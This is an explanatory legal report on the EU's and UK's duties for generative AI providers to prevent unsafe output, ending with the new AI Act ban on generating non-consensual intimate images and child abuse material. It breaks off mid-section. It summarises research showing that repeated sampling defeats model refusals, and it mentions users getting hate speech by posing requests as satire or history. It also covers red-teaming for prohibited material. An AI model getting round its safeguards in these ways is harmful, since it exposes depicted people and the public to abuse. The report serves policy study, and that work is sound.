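# Legal duties on generative AI providers to prevent unsafe output, and how the law defines "safe"

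## What generative AI providers are, and which laws govern what their systems produce

Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT or Midjourney, that produces new text, images, audio or video on request. It can also write a convincing phishing email or turn a stranger's photograph into a fake nude, and legislators have started to require the companies that develop and sell it to prevent some of this material. EU law calls these companies providers. Their obligations come from several laws, written at different times and for different purposes, and none of these laws contains a general definition of safe output. This report therefore uses "unsafe output" as a label for any generated content that a law requires a provider to prevent.

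### From request to output

A generative model is a neural network, a huge mathematical function with internal numbers called weights. Developers set these weights through training instead of writing rules for the model's behaviour. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), produced by more than 100 independent experts, developers first expose the network to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. They then refine it, for example by rewarding outputs that people prefer and penalising those they don't.

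A language model writes its answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the network gives every token in its vocabulary a score, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks the next token. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. If a token has score $z$ and the temperature is $T$, its probability is proportional to $e^{z/T}$, so a low temperature puts nearly all the probability on the top-scoring token and a high one spreads it out. At temperature zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token, which engineers call greedy decoding.

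Most image generators use diffusion, the dominant method for high-quality pictures according to the *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (2026), which describes an Alibaba model. In training, developers mix each picture with varying amounts of random noise and teach the network to remove the noise, using the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the software starts from pure noise and removes it in steps, guided at each step by the user's request in numerical form. Because the starting noise is random, the same request can produce different pictures, as *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains for Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, among others.

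Chance affects refusals too. Developers train models to decline certain requests, but a refusal consists of randomly drawn tokens like any other answer. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models, twenty times each, changing only the temperature and the seed, the number that fixes the random draws. Depending on the model, 18 to 28% of the requests did not get the same outcome (refusal, partial compliance or full compliance) on every run. Outcomes varied most for requests involving copyright and hardly at all for those about self-harm, though there were only 15 of the latter.

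In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five models each of 313 harmful requests 10,000 times, without trying to trick them. Under greedy decoding, where the model always picks the most likely next token, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When its answers were sampled randomly 10,000 times per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. This share rose for all five models, and for Olmo-3-7B, the safest of them, it went from 0.3% to 17.9%. An automated judge graded more than three million answers per model, so even rare grading errors could inflate the higher figures, which are probably best read as upper estimates.

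The number of harmful outputs a provider can expect matters for any legal duty. If a provider answers $n$ requests a day and each has a probability $\varepsilon$ of producing something harmful, it can expect $n\varepsilon$ harmful outputs a day. Angell and colleagues point out that a failure rate of one in a million, at a million requests a day, means one harmful output a day on average.

Developers also cannot read every possible output before release. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{500}$ possible answers that are 100 tokens long. Developers test samples instead. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) put the usual test set at hundreds to thousands of requests, compared with billions a day in actual use. Their method uses results from a small test to estimate the risk at a larger scale. When they predicted the risk among 90,000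 requests from a sample of 900, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. A provider can thus estimate roughly how often something will go wrong without knowing what the output will be.

### Who counts as a provider

Suppose a small company wants to offer an image generator on the web. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so the company pays a laboratory for access to an existing trained network, which is called the model. The company then adds a web page with a box for requests, a filter that checks requests and finished pictures, and terms of use. The model and these additions together form the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise calls GPT-5 a model and ChatGPT a system.

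The European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces the definitions of legal roles in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. A provider is any person or body that develops a system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name or trademark, whether paid or free. The company is therefore the provider of the image generator, even though it did not train a model. The Act also calls it a downstream provider, because its system integrates a model.

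The laboratory is itself a provider if its model is general-purpose, meaning that the model can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many different products. Some image models may be too narrow to qualify.

An advertising agency that makes posters with the generator is a deployer, the Act's word for anyone who uses a system under their own authority. The definition excludes personal, non-professional activity, so a father who makes birthday cards with the generator at home is neither a provider nor a deployer. The same exclusion covers someone who makes abusive pictures at home for private ends, so that conduct is left to criminal law.

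### The EU laws involved

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) has been in force since August 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk, prohibiting some practices outright, setting detailed requirements for high-risk uses and requiring transparency about chatbots and generated content. It also sets separate duties for general-purpose models. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine prohibited practices, including social scoring and the untargeted scraping of facial images. A July 2026 amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the ninth, which covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent. This prohibition has applied since 2 December 2026.

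The amendment also changed who supervises AI systems. The AI Office, part of the Commission, now has sole charge of most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model or belongs to the same corporate group as its developer. It also has sole charge of systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. The small company with the borrowed model falls outside both groups, so a national authority supervises it. If the laboratory opened its own image site using the same general-purpose model, the AI Office would normally supervise that site.

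The Digital Services Act of 2022 governs online services that carry other people's content. It sets rules on illegal content and requires the largest platforms and search engines to assess and reduce the risks their services create for society. These rules cover generative AI when a platform builds it into its service.

Two older branches of law, both recently revised, cover products in general. The General Product Safety Regulation of 2023 requires businesses to sell consumers only safe products. The Product Liability Directive of 2024 entitles people to compensation for damage caused by defective products, including software. The regulation applies directly in every EU member state, while the directive requires each state to pass national law to the same effect.

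Providers of general-purpose models can sign the July 2025 Code of Practice, which is not a law, to show that they comply with the AI Act.

### Which texts bind

An EU regulation consists of binding articles, preceded by recitals that explain the articles' purpose. A court may use a recital to interpret an unclear article, but a recital creates no duty by itself. This distinction matters in practice to AI providers because the articles tend to be short and the recitals detailed. In the EU's amendment, for example, the article on the new ban refers to "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures", and only a recital mentions refusal training or content filters as measures a provider could take.

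The European Commission issues guidelines that set out how it interprets the law. Its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), published in July 2026, cover the duty to be open about AI-generated content. Such guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what the AI Act means, as William Fry's *Time running out as AI transparency guidelines published* notes. But under the amended Act, member states must take the Commission's guidelines into account when they lay down and enforce penalties.

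A code of practice gives providers less legal protection than a harmonised standard, which is a technical specification that a European standards body has drawn up at the Commission's request. Providers who follow a harmonised standard have a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities treat them as compliant until someone shows otherwise. Codes give no such presumption, and a recital of the European Union's amendment describes their legal effect as limited. Providers may still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

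The Commission has endorsed a separate, voluntary 2026 code on marking and labelling generated content. Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act update* warns that companies that don't sign it may face closer scrutiny.

### Duties of means and duties of result

Lawyers distinguish a duty of means, which requires adequate effort, from a duty of result, which requires achieving or preventing a particular outcome. A surgeon normally has a duty of means, and so must treat a patient with proper care but is not obliged to cure them.

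The AI Act's rule on staff training imposes a duty of means. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their employees' understanding of AI, but they need not "guarantee any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". The duty to mark generated content seems to combine a duty of result with a duty of means. Providers must ensure that outputs carry a mark, but the mark has to be robust and reliable only as far as is technically feasible. On a natural reading, a provider who marks nothing is in breach, but a provider may not be in breach if a determined expert removes its mark.

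The choice between a duty of result and a duty of means matters more than usual for unsafe output. A strict duty of result would put a provider in breach at the first failure, and a popular service with a failure rate of one in a million would have its first failure within a day or so. A duty of means avoids this but leaves open how much effort is enough and who decides.

### Two duties that do not concern unsafe output

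Article 50(2) of the AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their outputs as artificial in a machine-readable form. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reproduces the wording, which exempts systems that merely assist with standard editing, systems that do not substantially alter the user's material, and uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime. The duty is meant to reduce deception, and it applies even to harmless images. An image of child abuse complies with Article 50 if it is marked, though it remains unlawful on other grounds.

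The marking duty is easy to confuse with the new ban because their dates overlap. Marking became compulsory on 2 August 2026, but providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December, the day the ban took effect. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), this four-month extension was a last-minute compromise between the six months that the Commission and the Council wanted and the three that Parliament wanted. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for failing to mark, and €35 million or 7% for breaching the ban, whichever is higher in each case. Smaller firms face lower ceilings.

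Whether a system is high-risk depends on what it is for, though the name can also be misread as referring to dangerous content. Software that sorts job applications, scores exams or decides who gets a loan can be high-risk, as can a safety component in a surgical robot, while an ordinary image generator is not. The requirements for high-risk systems address problems such as bias, poor accuracy, unpredictable behaviour and vulnerability to attack. They may well improve what a system produces, but they do not list prohibited outputs.

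These requirements also do not apply yet. Technical standards were late and several national authorities were not in place, so the European Union's amendment moved the start from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission had proposed making the date depend on when the standards were ready, but Cuatrecasas reports that Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates. Systems already on the market by then will generally have to meet the requirements only if their design changes significantly.

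### The missing definition

Article 3 of the AI Act originally contained 68 definitions, and the 2026 amendment added two about company size. None of them covers safe output, unsafe output or harmful content. Harm is also undefined, even though the Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. This concept of risk suits systems that fail occasionally and at random, but the article sets no numerical limit on either probability or severity. The article does define one kind of content, the deep fake, as generated or manipulated material that a person would wrongly take for authentic. The Act generally requires deep fakes to be labelled rather than prohibiting them.

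Legislators have used other concepts in place of safety. The Digital Services Act uses illegal content, meaning information that breaks EU or member state law. The December 2026 ban covers specific outputs. Rules for the most capable general-purpose models use systemic risk, roughly a risk of large-scale harm. The Digital Services Act uses the same term with a different meaning. Some rules concern harm to the person who receives the output, even if the content is lawful. Product liability depends on whether a product is defective, which depends on the safety people are entitled to expect. China uses a list of prohibited content and a test with a pass mark.

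## Illegal content as the measure of unsafe output

The simplest definition of unsafe output is output that breaks the law. Legislators who adopt it can rely on the limits that parliaments and courts have already set on what people may write, rather than create new ones for chatbots. It also gives providers some protection, because lawful output cannot put them in breach. The EU's Digital Services Act already defines illegal content, but its drafters had in mind websites that carry other people's posts. The European Parliament voted in 2023 for a general duty to keep models from generating illegal content, but the EU has never adopted one.

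### What the Digital Services Act counts as illegal

Article 3(h), which Prighter's *Chapter 1 (Art. 1 — 3) — General Provisions* reproduces, defines illegal content as "any information that, in itself or in relation to an activity", does not comply with EU law or with "the law of any Member State which is in compliance with Union law". The law can be on any subject. The definition includes material that would be harmless by itself but relates to an illegal activity. An advertisement for counterfeit handbags, for example, is illegal content because the sale is illegal.

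Recital 12 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) gives further examples, including online stalking, unauthorised use of copyright material, the illegal sale of live animals and images of child sexual abuse. Under the same recital, a witness's video of a possible crime is not illegal content merely because it shows the act, provided that recording and publishing the video is legal.

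Beyond such examples, the Act leaves what counts as illegal to other laws, mostly national ones, as the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS explains in *Illegal content*. A text is illegal content if it breaks EU law or the law of any of the 27 member states. These laws differ greatly, especially on hate speech and other political matters, as a 2024 article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog points out.

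A platform can handle this variety because it usually deals with a particular post that already exists. If a national authority orders it to act, the order must identify the post, cite the legal provision and cover no more territory than is strictly necessary. A joke that is criminal in one country can stay online in the other 26. To prevent illegal content, a chatbot provider would have to decide what to refuse before the text exists. It would have to either apply the strictest of 28 laws to every user, which would block a good deal of lawful speech, or keep a different set of refusals for each country.

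Article 8 of the Digital Services Act rules out any general obligation on online intermediaries to monitor what they store or to look for signs of illegal activity. Recital 30 adds that nothing in the Act creates a general obligation to take proactive measures against illegal content. Apart from the risk duties of the largest platforms and search engines, the Act requires companies to respond to illegal content once they know of it.

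### The duty that Parliament voted for

Parliament wanted the AI Act to go further, and in June 2023 it adopted its amendments to the Commission's proposal by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. Amendment 399 inserted an Article 28b on "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose AI models.

Paragraph 4(b) would have required providers to train, and where applicable design and develop, their models with "adequate safeguards" against generating content "in breach of Union law". The duty would have applied to providers of foundation models used in systems specifically intended to generate text, images, audio or video, and to anyone who specialised a foundation model into such a system. Open-source models would not have been exempt. The official text is on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database.

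This was a duty of means. The safeguards had to be adequate and in line with the generally acknowledged state of the art. A provider would probably not have been in breach just because its model occasionally produced something illegal. The paragraph also preserved fundamental rights, including freedom of expression, which seems to rule out complying by refusing every doubtful request.

Parliament's test was narrower than the one in the Digital Services Act, because it referred only to EU law. It would not have covered a text that broke only a national rule, such as one country's law against insulting its head of state. Providers would therefore not have had to compare 27 legal systems. However, much of the EU's law on illegal content consists of directives and similar instruments, which do not bind individuals directly. The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse, for instance, requires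 states to make certain acts criminal, and a person who commits one of those acts breaks the national law. Article 28b did not settle whether an image of child sexual abuse would be "in breach of Union law" or only in breach of the national law that implements the directive. Courts would presumably have read the phrase broadly, since the duty would otherwise not have covered such images, the most obvious content for it to address.

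The final AI Act of 2024 does not contain paragraph 4(b)'s duty to prevent illegal output, but it has versions of the paragraphs on either side. Paragraph 4(a), on telling people that they are dealing with an AI system, became a duty on providers to disclose that a chatbot is an AI system. Paragraph 4(c), which required a public summary of copyrighted training data, became a duty on providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. In place of paragraph 4(b), the Act has duties about systemic risk, which apply only to the most capable models, and, since December 2026, a ban on systems that produce two named kinds of content. Providers of less capable general-purpose models have no general duty under the Act to prevent illegal output.

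It is unclear why the negotiators dropped the safeguards duty. Parliament, the Council and the Commission worked out the final text in closed meetings in late 2023. Industry lobbying may have played a part, but at least one large company did not ask for the deletion. In *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2023), a set of recommendations sent to the negotiators that September, Microsoft argued that most risks depend on how people use a model, which its developer often cannot foresee. It proposed specific wording changes to Article 28b. These would have required providers to deal with "identified" risks instead of "reasonably foreseeable" ones, and would have removed the references to independent experts. They would also have deleted the copyright summary, which survived in some form in the final text. Microsoft proposed no changes to the safeguards duty.

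The negotiators may instead have dropped the paragraph simply because they replaced the whole of Article 28b with a new scheme, which has light duties for all general-purpose models and heavier ones for those that pose a systemic risk. This is an inference from the structure of the two texts, and no negotiator's account confirms it.

### Where legality depends on more than the text

If the duty had become law, providers would have had to apply it in systems that receive a request and little other information. Suppose a history teacher asks a chatbot for a typical piece of Holocaust denial so that pupils can practise refuting it. EU law requires member states to punish people who intentionally and publicly incite hatred against racial, religious or ethnic groups, and to punish public Holocaust denial in the same way where it is likely to stir up such hatred. German law makes an exception for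 teaching and research, so the same text can be legal to hand out in class but a crime to distribute to the public as a leaflet.

The chatbot cannot check whether the user is a teacher, and a Holocaust denier can give the same reason for asking as a teacher would. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026), an article on ChatGPT and the Digital Services Act, lists presenting a request for hate speech as satire or historical inquiry among the ways users can obtain illegal material. A provider can instruct its model to add context and rebuttals, which help the teacher and make the text less useful as propaganda, but the user can delete them.

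An invented criminal record raises a different problem because the user did not ask for it. A user asks about a neighbour, and the model, which does not look up facts unless its developers connect it to a source, adds a conviction for fraud. Whether this is defamation depends on national law, including its rules on fault and on how many people must see the statement. EU data protection law also requires personal data to be accurate, so the statement might have come under Parliament's Article 28b even though defamation is a national matter. In both cases, illegality depends on whether the neighbour has a conviction, which a classifier cannot determine from the finished sentence alone. The provider can make the system check sources or refuse all statements about crimes by private individuals, but refusing them all also blocks accurate summaries of court reports.

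Some material becomes illegal only when someone publishes it. Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026), in *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, give an example from German law, which treats realistic images of child sexual abuse more strictly than drawings or cartoons. A user who generates such a drawing commits no offence if they do not intend to spread it, but may commit one if they do, even though the picture and the request are the same. The provider generally cannot know what the user intends, so even a generator that makes only cartoons carries a legal risk.

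In these cases, legality depends on the purpose, the facts and what happens to the text afterwards, but a provider's safeguards mostly work on the request and the output. The definition causes fewer problems with material that is illegal for almost anyone to have. Realistic images of child sexual abuse are the closest to this, though even there the law may exempt criminal investigators and authorised testing.

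### Who provides the content that a chatbot writes

Chatbot providers would like to share a defence that website operators have. Under Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, a company that stores information provided by a user is not liable for that information if it does not know the information is illegal. Once the company finds out, it must act "expeditiously" to remove the content or block access to it. If someone claims damages, the company must also have been unaware of facts that made the illegality apparent. According to recital 22, a general awareness that the service contains illegal material does not count as knowledge. Under Article 7, a company does not lose the exemption merely because it searches for such material in good faith.

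The exemption depends on neutrality. *Platform Responsibility in the European Union* describes the case law behind it, including *Google France v. Louis Vuitton* and *L'Oréal v. eBay*, in which the Court of Justice distinguished services with a neutral role from those with an active one. Recital 18 of the Act makes the same distinction. A company cannot rely on the exemption if its active role gives it knowledge of the information or control over it, or if the company itself provides the information.

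A user might ask a generative AI system to write a letter accusing their landlord of theft. According to Lorente and Gardhouse, Hacker and colleagues argued in 2023 that such a service is not hosting, because the user requests the text but does not provide it; the model produces it. Hacker and colleagues also rely on *L'Oréal v. eBay*, in which the Court held that a platform can lose its neutral position by promoting its users' offers, a much smaller intervention than composing the text.

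The removal procedure, like the definition, fits chatbots poorly. Removal on notice works when content stays at an address where people can find and report it. A chatbot's answer goes to one person, and deleting it does not stop the model from producing a similar answer for someone else. The Act's definition of content moderation also covers only content that users provide, so a filter on a model's own output is, strictly speaking, not content moderation.

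Lorente and Gardhouse accept that a model's outputs are not hosted content, but argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service in other respects. Users provide prompts, and the service stores them so that users can return to a conversation. Users can also build custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT with added instructions and files, and publish them for others. An objection is that people who type a question are not asking anyone to store it. The reply is that an implied request is enough, since the Act uses the phrase "direct request" only for publication, not for storage. The argument is stronger for custom GPTs, whose makers upload material so that it stays available, than for prompts, which are stored as a by-product of the conversation.

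Mojica-Hanke and colleagues extend the exemption to generated images that a service keeps for its users. On their reading, the people responsible for the service face no criminal liability for storing an illegal image until they actually know of it and fail to act without delay. This is hard to reconcile with the view of Hacker and colleagues, since the provider's own model made the image. It is easier to defend where a user chooses to save a picture in an online gallery, because the user then decides what the service stores. Even then, the exemption would cover storing the picture but not creating it.

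A provider without the exemption is not automatically liable. Under Recital 17, the rules establish only when a provider cannot be liable, and other EU or national law determines when it is. Ordinary defamation law therefore applies to the letter about the landlord from the moment the system delivers the text, and the provider cannot avoid liability by deleting it after a complaint.

### When an image generator's makers commit a crime

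Mojica-Hanke and colleagues asked who is guilty under German criminal law when someone uses an image generator to make child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Two prosecutors from Bavaria's cybercrime office and two legal scholars worked through scenarios separately. Computer scientists compared their answers, and the group then discussed and resolved the differences.

In the basic scenario, a developer publishes a general-purpose model that makes realistic images. A user in Germany downloads it, runs it offline and deliberately generates CSAM. The developer used state-of-the-art methods during training to prevent this but has no contact with the model after its release. The terms of use do not mention CSAM.

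The user is the main offender. The person responsible for the model may be guilty of aiding and abetting by supplying the means. Only individuals can commit crimes under German law, so in a company the person responsible would be its legal representative, not the company itself or its programmers.

Criminal liability then depends on intent, because German law does not punish negligence in connection with CSAM. A developer who carelessly overlooks the danger is therefore not guilty. But conditional intent is enough, which means that a person recognises that a crime may result and accepts that possibility, even without wanting the crime to happen. A developer who sees the danger and releases the model anyway may be guilty on this basis. Technical experts will find it harder than others to claim they trusted that nobody would misuse an image generator.

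The group then changed the details of the scenario one at a time, with these results among others:

| Change to the basic scenario | Effect on the person responsible for the model |
|---|---|
| Another developer modifies the model and releases the new version | Liability shifts mainly to whoever modified it last |
| The model's stated purpose includes nudity | Prosecutors can use this as evidence of intent; if the stated purpose is CSAM, the intent is clear |
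| The terms of use forbid CSAM | The clause gives no protection and may show that the person foresaw the risk |
| Safeguards are outdated or missing | This may show that the person accepted the risk |
| The model runs as an online service | The person is more likely to learn of misuse, which can create duties to act |
| The service sells users' images and requests | Someone who knows that they include CSAM can be a main offender, for distributing it |
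| The server is abroad | German authorities can still prosecute |

The point about terms of use is the most questionable. A written prohibition shows that the provider thought of the danger, but conditional intent also requires that the provider accepted it, and a prohibition is at least as plausibly a sign that it did not. The argument is more convincing if the provider did nothing to enforce the prohibition.

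State-of-the-art safeguards are the developer's best defence. If they reduce the risk to a level that criminal law tolerates, Mojica-Hanke and colleagues consider aiding and abetting unlikely. This matters because the provider of any popular image generator knows that its safeguards will sometimes fail, and if this statistical knowledge were enough to establish intent, almost every large provider would be an accomplice.

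The safeguards have to be state of the art when the user gains access to the model. For an online service, this means at every request, and the provider can keep its filters up to date. For a downloadable model, it means at the time of download, not publication. A researcher who put a well-protected model in a permanent archive in 2024 could therefore be held to 2026 standards if somebody downloads it that year, even though the researcher cannot change the file. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues therefore advise developers to prefer hosted services, and suggest staged releases and ways to withdraw models from archives. Their advice would make open-source developers' work considerably harder, and they acknowledge that the law may unintentionally criminalize researchers who share their models.

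The AI Act can also influence a criminal case. A provider that carries out a risk assessment required by the Act should discover that its model can produce CSAM, and would then find it hard to claim ignorance. Skipping the assessment would not protect the provider, since a court could take the breach into account when it considers intent.

So far this is theory. The study reports no known criminal proceedings against a provider of generative AI, and it acknowledges that other experts might read the law differently. But it cites a precedent involving an internet provider. In 1998 a Munich court gave the head of CompuServe's German subsidiary a two-year suspended sentence because customers had used the company's internet service to reach CSAM. A higher court overturned the judgment the following year, but legislation did not settle the position of German providers until 2007.

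### New offences for those who make the tools

To convict a developer of aiding and abetting, prosecutors have to connect the developer with a crime that a user committed. Legislators in the EU and the UK have been writing offences that apply to the tool itself.

The EU is revising its 2011 directive on child sexual abuse. Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in June 2026, according to *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), an article by INHOPE, the international association of hotlines for reporting child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The revised rules cover AI-generated CSAM and AI systems "specifically designed or adapted" to produce it. As of 2 December 2026 the directive still needed formal adoption, and member states must then pass national laws before anyone can be prosecuted under the new rules. The wording seems to cover a person who retrains an ordinary image model on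 abuse images, but not the company that released the ordinary model. The relevant rule for that company is the AI Act's new ban, which can also apply to general systems without adequate safeguards.

The UK has moved faster. Since 29 June 2026, section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* has made it an offence to make, adapt, supply or offer to supply anything for use as a "purported intimate image generator". These tools, often called nudification apps, create fake intimate images of people and can be programs, electronic information or services. The maximum penalty is three years in prison, a fine or both.

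The UK offence depends on whether a reasonable person, having regard to all the circumstances, would consider that the developer made or supplied the thing for use as a generator of intimate images, not on what the developer knew or accepted, as aiding and abetting in Germany does. Developers have a defence if they can prove that they took "all reasonable steps" to stop people from using it to create such images without consent. The developer therefore has to produce the evidence about safeguards, whereas a German prosecutor would have to show that the developer accepted the risk. On paper, the UK defence also demands more than the "adequate" safeguards in Parliament's Article 28b, since omitting a single reasonable measure could defeat it.

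A company can commit the offence, and a director or manager who consented to it or connived in it is also guilty. The Act provides defences for criminal investigations, the intelligence services and the online safety work of Ofcom, the communications regulator. It also has its own hosting exception, which protects an internet service, such as a model-sharing website, that unknowingly stores a generator uploaded by a user, if the service removes it promptly on finding out. The exception does not protect a company that offers its own generator.

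The same Act contains a separate offence concerning generators of child sexual abuse images, which the government describes in its *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

The Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) has provided guidance to police on fake intimate images since 15 October 2026. The guidance is non-statutory and cannot change the elements of the offence. An app that advertises its ability to undress people in photographs plainly meets those elements. A general image generator that mostly makes posters but will also undress a stranger on request is a harder case, because a jury would first have to decide whether its provider supplied it "for use as" a generator of intimate images and, if so, whether the provider had taken every reasonable step.

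## The EU ban on systems that generate intimate images without consent or child abuse material

The EU's newest rule on unsafe output bans AI systems that generate nude or sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The ban has applied since 2 December 2026 under Article 5 of the AI Act. Because it covers systems rather than individual images, a provider can be in breach before anyone has used its system, and one such image does not necessarily put the provider in breach.

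Points (ba) and (bb) of Article 5(1) describe the two kinds of output the ban covers. Paragraph (1a) sets out when a provider or deployer is responsible, and paragraph (1b) exempts some image editing. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces all four provisions. Recitals 10 to 16 of the European Union's amendment explain them, and most of the practical detail is in recital 12 rather than in the binding text.

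### How the ban came about

The Commission proposed the amendment in November 2025 to delay and simplify parts of the AI Act, and its proposal did not contain the ban. A few weeks later, users of the chatbot Grok began creating sexualised images of women and girls and sharing them on X. According to Tech Policy Press' *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification But Key Challenges Remain*, Parliament and the Council both responded by proposing a ban under the AI Act. Irish Legal News' *EU ban on AI ‘nudifier’ apps takes effect after McNamara-led push* credits the Irish MEP Michael McNamara, who led Parliament's work on the amendment.

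Both institutions had a ban in their drafts by March 2026. In April, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann welcomed the plan in *Addition to the AI Act* (2026), a policy brief for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, but warned that a careless design could also prohibit legitimate uses. The negotiators reached a deal on 7 May. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), the deal covered systems sold for the purpose of creating such content, systems sold without reasonable safety measures against it, and deployers.

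The final text keeps these three parts but adds conditions to the one on safety measures. One addition helps providers, because missing safeguards breach the rule only if the prohibited output is also a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that users can obtain without significant technical modification. Other additions make the rule stricter. Safeguards must be "adequate" as well as reasonable, and must correct misuse as well as prevent it. Some of these conditions may already have been in the May deal, since the summary only outlines it. The legitimate uses that worried Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann appear in paragraph (1b) and, at much greater length, in recital 12.

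### What counts as an intimate image

Point (ba) covers "realistic images, videos, audio or similar material" of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of an identifiable person "engaged in sexually explicit activities". The list does not include text, so a chatbot that writes a sexual story about a user's colleague probably falls outside the ban, although the story may break other laws. The ban does cover a fake audio recording of the colleague having sex, made with a cloned voice.

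Under recital 12, realism depends on how the material depicts the person's face, voice or body. The setting need not be plausible, so a lifelike nude of a mayor standing on the Moon counts as realistic. The picture also doesn't have to match the person's real appearance. The ban would hardly work otherwise, because a generator produces the nude body without data on the real one. Cartoons and physically impossible bodies are outside the ban. A photographic face on a cartoon body is difficult to classify because only the face is realistic.

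The person must be identifiable, so point (ba) does not prevent a provider from offering lifelike nudes of people who don't exist. The amendment does not define "identifiable", but EU data protection law uses the same term and covers people who can be identified indirectly. If courts read it the same way here, a distinctive tattoo or a name in the caption could make someone identifiable even where the picture hides the face.

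Recital 12 lists the intimate parts as the genitals, the anus, the pubic area, bare buttocks, and bare female breasts, nipples or areolae. A realistic picture that reveals none of these and shows no explicit activity is outside the ban. An app that generates a picture of a stranger in a bikini is therefore generally lawful under point (ba), even if the picture is humiliating. This gives the provider a fairly clear line for its filters, though requests for a thong or a see-through dress are harder to classify.

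The ban covers manipulating existing pictures as well as generating new ones, but paragraph (1b) exempts edits that neither increase the exposure of intimate parts nor change the nature of the sexual activity. The paragraph clumsily provides that an AI "system" of this kind "shall not constitute manipulation", but the recital makes the meaning clear. A photo editor may brighten an intimate photograph, replace its background or add a title, even without the consent of the person in it. Removing a black bar from the same photograph would increase the exposure and so fall within the ban.

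Face swaps are less straightforward, but the ban probably covers them. Suppose an app puts a colleague's face on an actor in an existing pornographic video. A provider could try to rely on paragraph (1b), because the video shows as much of the body as before and the same sexual activity. But the colleague did not appear in the original, so the app has probably generated new material about them. The recital does not require the body to be the person's own, and it would be odd if the ban covered putting someone's face on an invented body but not on a real actor's body.

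### Five conditions for consent

Point (ba) does not apply if the person in the picture has given "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit consent for that generation or manipulation". The first four adjectives also appear in the general definition of consent in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law. The GDPR requires explicit consent only in certain situations, such as for using health data, whereas the AI Act's exception always requires all five qualities.

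Consent is not free if a partner obtains it with threats. It is specific only if it covers the particular picture, so someone who posts a holiday photograph, or who once posed nude, has not agreed to a generated nude. It is informed only if the person knows what the system will make and, presumably, what will happen to the result. Unambiguous consent requires a clear act, so silence does not count. Explicit consent also requires a statement of agreement, so handing over a photograph is not enough.

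The consent must also come from the person depicted. Many apps ask users to tick a box confirming that they have permission, but this records only the user's claim. Under recital 12, a system intended for intimate images should be distributed in a way that allows the depicted person's consent to be reliably collected and proved, in compliance with the GDPR. For example, an adult performer could license a lifelike copy of herself to a website that checks her identity and keeps her signed agreement. This business would remain legal under the ban, but allowing anonymous uploads would be very hard to defend.

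### Child sexual abuse material

Point (bb) relies on the definitions in points (c) and (e) of Article 2 of Directive 2011/93/EU, the directive on child sexual abuse, which defines a child as anyone under 18. Point (c) covers material that visually depicts a child in real or simulated sexually explicit conduct, and depictions of a child's sexual organs "for primarily sexual purposes". It also covers depictions of people who appear to be children, and realistic images of children who do not exist. Point (e) covers live performances for an audience, including online.

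This definition is broader than point (ba). It does not require an identifiable person, so it covers invented children. Consent is irrelevant. Paragraph (1b) does not apply, so a tool for brightening or sharpening abuse images is not exempt. For depictions of sexual organs, however, the purpose matters, so an illustration in a paediatrics textbook is not CSAM. Whether drawings count is less certain, because the directive requires realism in one part of its definition but not in the part on people who appear to be children.

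Because the ban refers to the directive, its scope may also change when the EU adopts the revised version. References to an old directive normally become references to the one that replaces it.

The ban does not apply where national law provides a "without right" defence, meaning that the person was legally entitled to do what would otherwise be a crime. Recital 13 gives the example of police who generate CSAM to investigate an offence. It also mentions red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, if this is done to check compliance with the ban. Providers need this defence because they have to show that their safeguards work, and the most direct test is to try to produce the prohibited material. But because the defence depends on national law, the same test could be lawful in one member state and a crime in another. A cautious provider would have to get legal advice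 before testing, or test indirectly, for example by checking whether the system refuses requests before it generates anything.

Testing for nudes of adults is easier. There is no corresponding defence, but testers can use photographs of colleagues who have consented.

### When a provider is in breach

A provider breaches the ban by placing a system on the EU market or putting it into service, but only in the two situations described in paragraph (1a).

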